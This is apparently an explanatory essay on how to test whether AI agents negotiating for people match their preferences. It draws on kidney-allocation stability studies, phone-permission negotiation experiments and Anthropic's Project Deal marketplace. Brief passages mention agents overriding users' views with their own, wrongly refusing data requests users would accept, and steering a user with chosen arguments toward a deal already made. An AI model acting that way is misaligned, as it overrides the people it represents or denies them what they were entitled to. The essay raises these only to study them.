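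## Asking the same moral question twice: kidney allocation and unstable preferences

Asking Ana which answer she stands by works only if she would still stand by it next week. To test how stable moral answers are, researchers have asked people the same questions several times. In one group of experiments, participants decide which of two patients gets the only available kidney. Participants gain nothing either way, so self-interest can't explain why their answers change.

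### How often people change their answer

In the two studies reported in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only their order. The first study had 15 participants and the second had 40, according to *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a reanalysis of the data by Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025). The first study described each patient by four facts: number of dependents, years of life the transplant would add, drinks per day and past crimes. The second used five, including years on the waiting list. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They did so more often when they found a case difficult and took longer to decide.

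Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with many more people. They analysed 404 of the 1,410 participants: those who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by eight facts. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The software shuffled the order of the facts and the patients' positions so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

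The six pairs differed in how much the facts conflicted. In the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the other four, the facts split evenly. For example, one patient had three dependent children and a normal weight, but had two convictions for violent crimes and had one drink a day. The other had no convictions and didn't drink, but was obese and had no children. The two were otherwise equal.

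People departed from their most frequent answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and they were significantly less consistent when the facts split evenly. This measure makes erratic people look steadier than they are, because whichever patient they pick more often counts as their usual choice. Someone who answered the same pair six times by tossing a coin would appear 66% consistent on average.

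Keswani and colleagues chose the six pairs from a pilot study to cover a wide range of disagreement, so the rates don't describe a typical case. People who return for three sessions may also be more careful than those who drop out, which could affect the rates.

People also seem to change their answers to moral questions that aren't about kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about six dilemmas in which harming one person would save others, then asked again about a week later. On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a dilemma, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Answers to other moral questionnaires had been about as unstable.

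### The most that any encoding can match

Unstable answers limit how well an encoding can predict its owner. Suppose Ana gives her usual answer to a case with probability p each time. Two of her answers agree if she gives the usual one both times or the unusual one both times:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

If two of her answers to the same question agree 85% of the time, then p, the probability that she gives her usual answer, is about 0.92. Even an encoding that captures her views perfectly can do no better than predict her usual answer every time, so its expected match rate can't exceed about 92%.

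This calculation assumes two options, a p that stays the same over time, and answers that don't influence one another. If Ana remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, the calculated ceiling will be too high. If her views shift between the two answers, an encoding that tracks the change could exceed the ceiling. So could one that accounts for the cause of her lapses, such as a tendency to favour the patient shown on the left.

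The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every case, which the kidney results contradict. Suppose Ana never wavers in 70% of cases and in effect tosses a coin in the other 30%. Her answers still agree 85% of the time, because half of the coin tosses agree by luck. But an encoding can match only half of the tossed answers, so its ceiling is 85% instead of 92%. Those are the two extremes, and any other mixture of easy and hard cases falls between them:

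| Two answers agree | Ceiling if all cases are equally unstable | Ceiling if some answers never vary and the rest are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 85% | 92% | 85% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |

A tester also needs to know which kind of consistency a study reports. Keswani and colleagues compare each answer with the person's usual one, so their figures estimate p directly. If a person departs from their usual answer to a pair 20% of the time, the ceiling for that pair is about 80%. Treating that 80% as the rate of agreement between two answers and putting it into the formula would give a ceiling of 89%, which is too high.

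The encoding of Ana's preferences matched 16 of 20 held-out choices, or 80%, which is a better result if the ceiling is 92% rather than 100%. Guessing would match 50%, so the encoding scores 30 of the 42 percentage points available above chance. But the tester would have to measure Ana's own ceiling, and 20 repeated questions are too few. If she gave the same answer to 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for how often she repeats her answers would run from about 64% to 95%. Even if all cases were equally unstable, her ceiling could be anywhere from 76% to 97%.

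Cousins and colleagues fitted several kinds of statistical model to each person in the data from Boerstler and colleagues. Models that worked in quite different ways all predicted about 90% of held-out choices, which suggests that they may have been close to the highest accuracy possible given how often people change their answers. The comparison is rough, because the 10% to 18% rate of change comes from controversial cases and the 90% from a sample of all the choices. For one participant, even the best model predicted only 78% of choices. That person may have answered erratically or followed a rule that the models missed. Repeating questions can help show which, because if someone answers consistently but the model still predicts poorly, it must be failing to capture their preferences.

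Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, surveyed 1,052 American adults twice, two weeks apart. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. A language model given a long interview with each person and that person's other survey answers matched 72.8% of their answers, which is 92% of the rate at which people matched themselves. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a different set of simulated people with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which the people they simulated repeated their own answers.

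These percentages overstate how close the simulations are to perfect. In the survey by Park and colleagues, always predicting the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the retest figure of 79.5%. A model could also score above 79.5%, because the retest compares two answers that can both vary, whereas a model can give the person's usual answer every time. On a question with two options, 79.5% agreement would allow a match rate of up to 88%.

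### Why a later answer may differ

Suppose Ana's agent lets Ben's prescription go first, and three weeks later she tells a tester that her groceries should have had priority. Whether this counts against the agreement depends on why her answer changed.

She may have a fixed preference but answer differently by chance, because she is tired, misreads a detail or finds the two claims almost equal. Many methods of learning preferences assume something like this. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person gives fixed weights to goals such as survival and equity. In its model, a person can pick the worse option only if the two are almost equally good.

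If Ana gives her usual answer 92% of the time, she'll contradict a correct encoding 8% of the time and an incorrect one 92% of the time. One contradiction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 11.5 in favour of the encoding being wrong. In a close case where she gives her usual answer only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. Repeating the question makes the check more reliable. At 92%, the majority of three independent answers will be her usual one about 98% of the time. If she wavers only between options she values almost equally, a mistake also does her little harm.

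Noise in people's answers matters more when a system chooses each question from earlier answers, because one stray answer can lead it to ask the wrong questions next. Simulations by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, suggest that this approach can still work if answers are fairly stable and the system's model fits how the person decides.

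Keswani and colleagues argue in *Moral Change or Noise?* that the instability they found isn't just noise, because it was higher when people found a case difficult, weighed more facts or thought for longer. But noise around a fixed preference would also cause the most changes in close cases. Their measure of difficulty is also partly circular, because it comes from a model fitted to each person's choices, and erratic choices make such a model treat every case as closer. The difference between the easy and hard pairs avoids this circularity, but chance variation could also explain it.

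Alternatively, Ana may have had no settled view until someone asked her. In what psychologists call preference construction, people form a preference while answering a question, and the wording and context help shape it. *Moral Preference Reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgments can reverse when the task changes, for instance when they have to rate options.

Preference construction could also explain why, in the kidney experiment, the 196 people whose answers were steadier than the median relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues note that these people may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or getting tired, which would favor their earlier answers. Their choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

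If Ana constructs her preference on the spot, asking her again three weeks later produces a new preference under new conditions, not the one her agent should have followed. The tester can at least repeat the original wording, then try another format, such as asking her to rate each claim separately. If her answer changes with the format, she has no settled preference about this case for the encoding to match, and the tester should record the result as undetermined. She may still hold to her rule against taking money from someone ill however the tester asks, in which case the tester can still fairly check the agreement against that rule.

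Finally, Ana may have thought about the case and changed her mind. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney, and four changed an opinion while explaining their reasons. One first said a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then decided it was a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their decisions, and some said more information might change their answer.

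Considered changes of mind may be less common in surveys that don't ask for reasons. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that changes in people's moral judgments were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons.

If Ana has changed her mind, the agreement may have matched her view when it was made and still conflict with the one she holds now. The tester needs a dated record of her earlier view to judge the agent. Her new view gives her a good reason to renegotiate any standing arrangement she and Ben have about the robot.

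A series of answers can help distinguish a change of mind from noise. If Ana chooses Ben, Ben, herself, Ben and Ben, the third answer was probably a lapse. If she chooses Ben twice and then herself three times, she has more likely changed her mind, especially if she gives a reason and her answers to similar cases change in the same way. Noise should make two answers differ about as often whether they are given an hour or a week apart, whereas changes of mind accumulate and so should make answers differ more often over the longer gap.

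Keswani and colleagues found only weak signs that changes in people's preferences accumulate over time. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). A more direct test would compare how often people changed their answers within a session and between sessions. The design allows this because each repeated pair came up twice per session. The experiment covered only days, so we can't tell from it how much people's views change over months.

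An encoding can still become less reliable over time for some people. For the 153 participants who were less stable than the median in both their answers and their fitted models, predictions became significantly worse with time in three out of four tests. An agent that negotiates for someone like this should check its encoding more often.

### Which preference should count?

Even if the tester knows why Ana's answer changed, someone still has to decide which answer the agreement should match. The simplest option is what she preferred when the agent acted. This keeps her in charge and is the easiest standard to check, although her answers may vary even within a day.

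In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences shown by their behaviour and the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational. He objects to relying on behaviour partly because people may want things that harm themselves or others. They may also be mistaken about the facts. Ana might put her groceries first because she thinks Ben's prescription is for hay fever, when it's for a heart condition. A defender of current preferences can reply that her mistakes are hers to correct, and that an agent overriding her may substitute its own views, as the simulated trustees did when voting on immigration.

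The economist John Harsanyi favored correcting such mistakes. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he distinguished the preferences people show, which may rest on errors, from their true preferences, which are what they would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Under this standard, an answer Ana gave because she was tired would not count, but one she changed after learning about Ben's heart would.

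Nobody can observe a perfectly informed Ana, and a checker who has to imagine her may attribute their own opinions to her. But a test doesn't need perfect information. The checker can tell Ana what the prescription is for and ask her again, which shows whether that fact matters to her. People can also say what they would want to know, as some of the kidney participants did. The checker can then use a real person's answer instead of guessing what an ideal person would say, though this can't correct errors that nobody has noticed.

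A third standard is the preference that a person endorses after considering the reasons for and against it. Gabriel looks for fair principles that people could endorse in this way despite their different moral beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong foundation. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so AI systems should instead follow standards that suit the systems' social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For an agent like Ana's, one such standard might be to follow the principles she has confirmed and to consult her when they conflict.

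However, reflection has no natural end, and its outcome may depend on which arguments someone hears first. An agent that supplies the arguments could steer its user towards an agreement it has already made. Shared standards could also override a sincere but unusual view. A supporter could propose testing whether Ana reaches the same conclusion when the arguments come in a different order or from someone with no stake in the deal. The standards could also require a negotiating agent to represent its user's own view faithfully, within limits that protect other people.

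To use this standard, a tester has to collect reasons as well as choices, as Keswani and colleagues also recommend. Reasons don't necessarily improve predictions. When Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models people's explanations of their choices, none of the models predicted better than weights learned from the choices alone. But reasons can help a tester judge whether Ana was tired or had changed her mind.

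The same delivery can meet one of the three standards and fail another. Suppose Ana's agent gets her groceries delivered first, as she wanted that day. When she learns about Ben's heart condition, she says his prescription should have gone first. After a week's thought, she returns to her original answer, because the pharmacy would have brought the medicine to Ben's door and he chose to have it left in the lobby. The agreement fits what she wanted at the time and what she endorses on reflection, but not what she wanted when she first learned about his condition. A company could report whichever answer suits it, so the tester should choose the standard before questioning her.

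## Phone permissions: asking people whether they regret the agreement

The answers people gave in the kidney studies affected nobody. A checker learns more from a stakeholder's later judgement of an agreement if that agreement affects the stakeholder. In *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*, Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022) had agents negotiate over the data on people's own phones. The researchers then showed participants some of what they had shared and asked whether they regretted sharing it.

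### How the agents trade data for money

An app asks for up to five kinds of data: contacts, text messages, photos, browsing history and the list of installed apps. The user's agent proposes a set of permissions, such as contacts and messages only, and the service provider's agent replies with the price it would pay for them. The user's agent can then accept, ask for a price on a different set, or end the negotiation. Earlier offers stay open. Filipczuk and colleagues call this the partial-complete offer protocol. It suits privacy negotiations because people usually know what they would rather not share but have little idea what their data is worth to a company.

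Five permissions make 32 possible sets, and each request for a price costs the user 10 points (100 points are worth £1). The agent decides when to ask using a search rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. Suppose a set is equally likely to be worth 10 or 50 points to the user, after subtracting her loss of privacy. If her best offer so far is worth 20, asking gains her 30 points half the time, or 15 on average, which is more than the request costs. If her best offer is worth 35, the average gain is only 7.5. The break-even value is 30. The agent calculates this value for every set, asks about the set with the highest one first, and stops when the best offer so far is worth more than the break-even value of every remaining set.

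This strategy is optimal only if the agent knows what each set is worth to the user. The agent gives each kind of data a weight, which it learns from her decisions. If she turns down one offer and accepts another, it infers that she values the second at least as much. A person's decisions often contradict one another, so the agent picks the weights that conflict with them least.

Filipczuk and colleagues tested two versions of the agent. Agent 1 starts with weights based on other people's decisions and adjusts them after each negotiation to fit the user's own decisions. Agent 2 assigns the user to one of three privacy types and uses weights learned from earlier users of that type. It first classifies her with a three-question survey by the privacy researcher Alan Westin, then reclassifies her by the percentage of permissions she grants. A user who grants under 33% is a "fundamentalist", one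 who grants 33% to 66% is a "pragmatist", and one who grants more is "unconcerned".

### An experiment with real phones

The participants were 132 students at the University of Southampton, in four groups of 33. Each made decisions in eight rounds with different maximum rewards and earned between £5 and £10 in total. The take-it-or-leave-it group could only accept or decline a randomly chosen set of permissions. The manual group also started from random settings but could change them and request new prices. In the other two groups, Agent 1 or Agent 2 negotiated the starting offer, which participants could change in the same way. The participants did not know that an agent was involved.

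The researchers told participants that any data they shared would appear on a public website. This was untrue, and the researchers told them so afterwards. After each round, the app showed three randomly selected items of each kind of data the participant had shared, and the participant pressed "Happy" or "Regret" for each kind.

Participants couldn't withdraw data they had agreed to share. *Negotiation as an Interaction Mechanism for Deciding App Permissions* (Baarslag, Marreiros and colleagues, 2016) had allowed withdrawal at this stage in a pilot with seven people. Many of them shared freely because they knew they could undo it, so the measurement changed the behaviour it was meant to assess.

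People granted permissions over 2.5 times as often when they could negotiate. On average they regretted 15.96% of the permissions they granted, with no significant difference between the groups. The other results varied:

| Group | Starting settings left unchanged | Perceived effort, from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Take it or leave it | – | 4.19 |
| Manual negotiation | 60.76% | 5.33 |
| Agent 1 (individual) | 58.86% | 5.88 |
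| Agent 2 (privacy type) | 65.23% | 3.55 |

People regretted sharing contacts most often (27.78%) and their list of apps least often (3.55%). The journal article uses these figures to describe contacts as the most shared data and apps as the least shared, but it also lists apps among the data people shared often. Filipczuk's thesis, *Consent Mechanisms in Privacy Engineering* (2021), appears to present the figures as rates of regret, which fits better.

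The effort scores are weak evidence that agents save work. Agent 1's users reported the most effort, and the gap between Agent 2 and take-it-or-leave-it is small compared with how much individual ratings varied.

### Why these answers are worth more than a survey

Participants earned more money by sharing more, but as far as they knew, doing so also put their messages and photos online. People who rated imaginary group photos faced neither consequence.

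The cover story seems to have worked. Half of the data came from an earlier experiment, which Baarslag and other colleagues (2017) reported in *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management*. They interviewed 11 of the 66 participants in that experiment, whose answers suggested they believed the website was real. But the check was informal and small, and anyone who doubted the story would probably have shared more and regretted less.

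The review screen also made the consequences concrete. Someone may agree to share "messages" without thinking of any in particular, which is harder to do when looking at three actual texts.

Finally, the take-it-or-leave-it group provides a baseline for the 16% regret rate. People in that group regretted a similar share without negotiation, so the rate is not clear evidence that the negotiation was poor.

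The comparison is flawed, though, because the researchers combined two rounds of recruitment and so didn't assign all 132 people to the four groups at once. Even within the 2017 experiment, the manual group must have finished before the agent's group began, because the agent learned its weights from everyone in the manual group. Students recruited at different times may differ in how they feel about privacy.

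### More permissions, and more of them regretted

Filipczuk and colleagues consider it a good sign that people shared more without regretting a larger share. But if the share stays the same, the number of regretted permissions grows with the total. Suppose people grant 100 permissions and regret 16 under take-it-or-leave-it, and grant 250 and regret 40 with negotiation. Negotiation has then added 126 permissions they are happy with and 24 they regret. If one regretted permission does more harm than about five of the others do good, negotiation has left people worse off.

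The design also explains much of the increase in sharing. If each kind of data had an even chance of appearing in a take-it-or-leave-it offer, someone willing to share everything could grant only half of the permissions on average. In a negotiation, the same person could grant all five, so their rate would double even though their preferences hadn't changed. The increase could be larger for someone who objects only to sharing photos, because they had to decline every take-it-or-leave-it offer that included photos.

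The experiment showed no sign that negotiation lowered the share of permissions people regretted, even though they could remove the ones they didn't want. But it may have been too small to detect such an effect. The 66 participants in the 2017 experiment, all of whom could negotiate, shared 3,090 items. At three items per permission, they granted about 1,030 permissions, or 39% of the 2,640 possible. If the take-it-or-leave-it group granted permissions 2.5 times less often than they did, its 33 members granted about 200 in total. Treating those as independent answers gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way on a regret rate of 16%. The true margin is wider because each person gave several answers.

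Another explanation is that the permissions were too broad. Participants often regretted sharing a particular contact or photo, not contacts or photos in general. An agent that can only share all photos or none can't prevent this kind of regret, however well it learns the user's weights. Filipczuk's public dataset (2021) includes the raw data, so other researchers could compare the number of regretted permissions in each group as well as the rate.

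### What the regret button misses

The app asked about regret only for permissions that people had granted. So an agent that refused every request would have a regret count of zero, even though its users might have been glad to share their list of apps for 20p. In a negotiation, an agent that wrongly refuses a request fails to represent the stakeholder as much as one that wrongly discloses data.

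Such refusals seem to happen. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data a future personal assistant should share in various imagined situations. Participants often gave too little permission as well as too much.

A better review screen would also show people samples of the data they had refused to share, along with the price they had turned down, and ask whether they would rather have accepted. Their answers are needed to judge how strongly pressing "Happy" indicates that a disclosure suited someone. If people said they would have been happy to share most of what they had refused, pressing the button would be weak evidence.

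Three items are also a small sample. If 1% of someone's photos would embarrass them, three random photos will include an embarrassing one only about 3% of the time. Using three items was fair in the experiment, because only the selected items were supposed to appear online. But a real app with permission to read photos can usually read many more, so a "Happy" based on three photos is weak evidence of how the user would feel about sharing all of them.

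Participants also answered only moments after sharing, before a friend could complain or an employer could find the website. The button therefore measured how they felt on seeing the data, but not any later regret over what others did with it.

### When people correct the agent

Participants could change the agent's offer before accepting it, so the regret rate describes agreements that they had already corrected. To measure the agent's own offers, Filipczuk and colleagues counted these corrections:

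accuracy = permission settings the user left unchanged ÷ 5

Agent 2's average of 65% means that people changed about 1.7 of its five settings per round. Counting these changes is useful because it measures behaviour and takes no extra time from the user. But people can leave a setting alone without agreeing with it. In the 2017 interviews, some said they had forgotten to change settings before accepting, and one took a ticked box for photos as a hint that photos were worth more. Changing a setting also meant giving up 10 points for a new price, which is 40% of the maximum reward in the rounds that offered the least.

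The manual group lets us estimate how often this happened. Random settings should suit people half the time, yet this group left 61% of them unchanged. If people always kept a setting that suited them, they must also have kept about 22% of those that didn't, since 50% + (22% × 50%) = 61%. If people in the other groups overlooked unsuitable settings at the same rate, we can correct the agents' scores:

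| Starting settings | Left unchanged | Estimated to suit the user |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61% | 50% |
| Agent 1 | 59% | 48% |
| Agent 2 | 65% | 56% |

On this estimate, Agent 2 was slightly better than chance and Agent 1 was no better than chance. The estimate is rough, because a starting setting might also persuade someone to try sharing data and then feel fine about it. Agent 1 improved with practice, and in the seventh round it beat both Agent 2 and the random settings. It might have stayed ahead with more rounds, but one round is little evidence of that.

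Newer systems seem to predict permissions better. Wu and colleagues built one that uses a language model and the decisions of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of people's decisions, but only 66.9% without a person's own history. These decisions were about imagined situations, with no money or real data involved, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Agent 2's 65%.

Researchers could test the agent alone by making its offer final in a few randomly chosen rounds and measuring regret in those rounds. They should also tell some participants that an agent is negotiating. Participants in the original experiment didn't know about the agent, so none of them accepted its settings out of trust in it, but people who use such agents in practice will know about them.

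That knowledge may make them worse at spotting mistakes. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to a friend, and then compare it with one written by an AI agent. The agent's message always revealed something sensitive, but 48% of participants preferred it or thought both were good. Harmful disclosures would have risen from 15.7% to 38.4% if participants had sent the agent's message whenever they preferred it, and to 55.0% if they had also sent it whenever they liked both.

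Zhang and colleagues pointed out to participants exactly what the message revealed and to whom, then used the participants' own ratings to judge harm. So the same people approved of a message and then rated its contents as harmful. The personal data was invented and the language models are now old, but the result supports showing people specific disclosures instead of asking whether they like the agreement overall.

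### Do people act on their privacy concerns?

People often say they care about privacy and then give their data away, which researchers call the privacy paradox. This is another reason to prefer the phone experiment to a survey. The 2017 experiment found some evidence of the paradox. Participants' answers to Westin's survey, which asks, for example, whether consumers have lost control of their personal information, poorly predicted what they shared.

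Answers to a more specific question predicted sharing much better. After the eight rounds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how sensitive they were about sharing each kind of data. Those who gave higher ratings shared less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.79 for contacts, messages and photos, and between −0.26 and −0.45 for apps and browsing history. Some of the supposed gap between concern and behaviour may therefore come from asking people about companies in general and then measuring their decisions about their own photos.

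However, people gave these ratings after they made their decisions. Someone who had just refused to share photos eight times might call themselves sensitive about photos to seem consistent. Asking a week before the experiment would avoid this. The correlations were also no stronger overall with an agent than with random settings, so the good fit probably comes more from people's freedom to change the settings than from the agent's skill.

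### Which privacy preferences are ethical?

Someone who hides their browsing history to avoid embarrassment is protecting their own interests, while someone who refuses to sell a friend's phone number is protecting the friend from harm. Either motive could lead to the same rating for "I am sensitive about sharing the contacts stored on my phone", so a checker can't tell from the rating whether the preference is an ethical one.

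Most of the seven people in the pilot by Baarslag and colleagues felt that they had no right to make decisions about other people's contact details, and that selling those details was wrong. But many were less reluctant when they barely knew the person or disliked them, especially if they were offered more points. Similar ethical concerns may explain the high rate of regret about contacts in the main experiment, since participants saw the names of people whose details they had exposed, but the researchers didn't ask for reasons. The contacts were third parties to the agreement, and nobody asked them whether they regretted it.

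The agents' utility function can't express a refusal to sell at any price. If the agent learns that sharing contacts lowers the user's utility by 30 points, it will refuse an offer worth 28 points and accept one worth 35. That is reasonable for someone who finds sharing contacts mildly unpleasant, but wrong for someone who thinks her contacts' details aren't hers to sell, just as an extra £5 was wrong for Ana. With rewards capped at £1 a round, both people might refuse every offer and look identical to the agent. A tester could distinguish them by asking whom they are trying to protect and whether any price would change their answer. For the second person, the encoding needs a firm rule against sharing contacts instead of a larger weight.

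## An office marketplace: when satisfied people were represented less well

The students in the phone experiment judged the permissions they had granted without seeing what else their agent could have agreed to, so we can't learn from their answers whether people notice when an agent represents them badly. Testing that requires agents that differ in skill but work for the same people. *Project Deal* (2026) reports such an experiment, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, ran on its own staff.

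### Four copies of one market

In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco let agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's written instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking their users for approval. The users couldn't step in.

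Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and instructions. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker one. Only one copy, an all-Opus one, was real. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods. They saw their results from all four copies and answered a survey about them before learning which copy was real or how the four differed.

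A random draw decided who got which model, and many people had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, so the comparison isn't distorted by some people having better things to sell.

### What the weaker model cost

Opus did better on most of the measures that Anthropic could count:

| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item, sold once by each model (44 items) | $3.64 higher |
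| Price when selling, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.45 lower |

The median price was $12, so these are large differences for a single item. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People took part in five or six deals each on average, so someone represented by Haiku would have been roughly $14 worse off on prices and made about two fewer deals.

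The price estimates may be somewhat too high. The random draw determined who had which model, but not which deals took place. Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers as well as at bargaining with them. More deals also aren't always better for the user. For example, one agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its user already owned.

### Could people tell which agent had served them better?

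Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4, the middle of the scale, doesn't show that the individual deals were fair, because a set of very unfair deals, half to each side, would also average 4. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent's advantage would also cancel out in the average, since it would push the ratings one way when the agent sold and the other way when it bought.

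The ranking question is more informative. Participants ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Across the two mixed markets, 28 participants were represented by Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the set that Opus had negotiated and 11 preferred Haiku's.

If all 28 people had picked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time. But the result is also compatible with a real preference for Opus, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would prefer the Opus set runs from about 42% to 76%. If the true share were 61%, as in the sample, a study of 28 people would have only about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 170 people. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.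 A safer conclusion is that most people didn't see a large difference, since a 17–11 split is about twice as likely if people choose at random as it would be if three-quarters of them preferred the Opus set.

People preferred the set from Opus 17 times and the set from Haiku 11 times, so the ranking has a likelihood ratio of 17 ÷ 11, or about 1.5. If we knew which set a person preferred, our chance of correctly guessing which one came from Opus would rise from 50% to 61%. The confidence interval for the ratio is 0.7 to 3.2.

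A simple "satisfied" is probably even weaker evidence that someone had the stronger model. On a seven-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.217 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and people are satisfied with 70% of Haiku's deals, a shift of 0.217 points would make them satisfied with about 75% of Opus's. The ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.70, or 1.07, so hearing that someone is satisfied would raise the chance that they had the stronger model from 50% to 52%. Even a shift of 0.7 points, about the largest consistent with the data, would give a ratio of only 1.2.

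The participants were unusual in that they had volunteered, worked for the company whose product they were judging, and were trading with colleagues. Eight of the 69 never started the survey and another nine didn't finish it, although everyone who started reached the ranking question. If unhappy people were more likely to give up, the answers to later questions will look too positive. Participants also answered before they exchanged any goods, so they were judging a list of deals rather than the goods themselves.

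### When a lower price is a success

The results so far are measured in money, which may be a poor measure for some participants, as it was for Dana, the buyer who wanted to split the difference. One participant, whom Anthropic calls Mark, told the interviewer that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". He saw the market as a chance to help other people take up hobbies.

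Suppose Mark's agent sells a set of paints to a colleague for $3.64 less than a stronger agent would have got. If each dollar the colleague saves is worth 50 cents to Mark, the lower price leaves him only $1.82 worse off. He would still prefer the higher price, as would anyone who values a colleague's dollar at less than their own. But getting the higher price may have taken some haggling, and if avoiding that is worth more than $1.82 to Mark, he would prefer the lower price.

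Mark may care more about the number of deals than the prices, since he wanted to help people trade. On that measure, the stronger model would probably have served him better. So the weaker agent may have failed him, but we can't tell from the price alone. We also can't tell how many of the 11 people who preferred Haiku's results had a reason like Mark's and how many chose by luck.

To tell whether Mark's agent was in fact nice, one would have to read its messages. Participants' instructions about bargaining had little measurable effect on the terms. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for a cowboy down on his luck, and his agent stayed in character throughout its negotiations. So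 a request for kindness might change what an agent writes without changing the price.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later experiment with a measure closer to what people wanted. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the experimenters compared this ranking with the agent's. After a five-minute chat with its user, the agent put two books in the same order as the user 61% of the time; guessing would have matched 50% of the time. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users. If the same was true in the first market, where the interviews were also short, more skilful negotiation would have fixed only part of the problem.

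### Defending a choice one never made

A real stakeholder is less able to judge an agreement than Anthropic's participants were, because she usually sees only one. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 doesn't learn that it could have sold for $65.

People may also approve of an agreement that contradicts their own earlier answers. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons, and people could be led to explain why they had chosen a face they had rejected. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* recounts this experiment on what psychologists call choice blindness.

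Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral views. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half of the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues from the news, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale as a way to fight crime and terrorism.

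Some of the questionnaire's statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed statements underneath, next to the original ratings. A person who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

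Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed statements about current issues. These figures include cases where participants said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

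People were more likely to notice a reversal if they felt strongly about the statement. Even so, they missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals.

Participants accepted about 53% of the reversed statements, so acceptance is weak evidence that a statement matches someone's real answer. Even if people always accepted their real answers, the likelihood ratio for acceptance would be only about 1.9 (1 ÷ 0.53). A correction is much stronger evidence that a statement was reversed, because people should rarely correct an unchanged answer.

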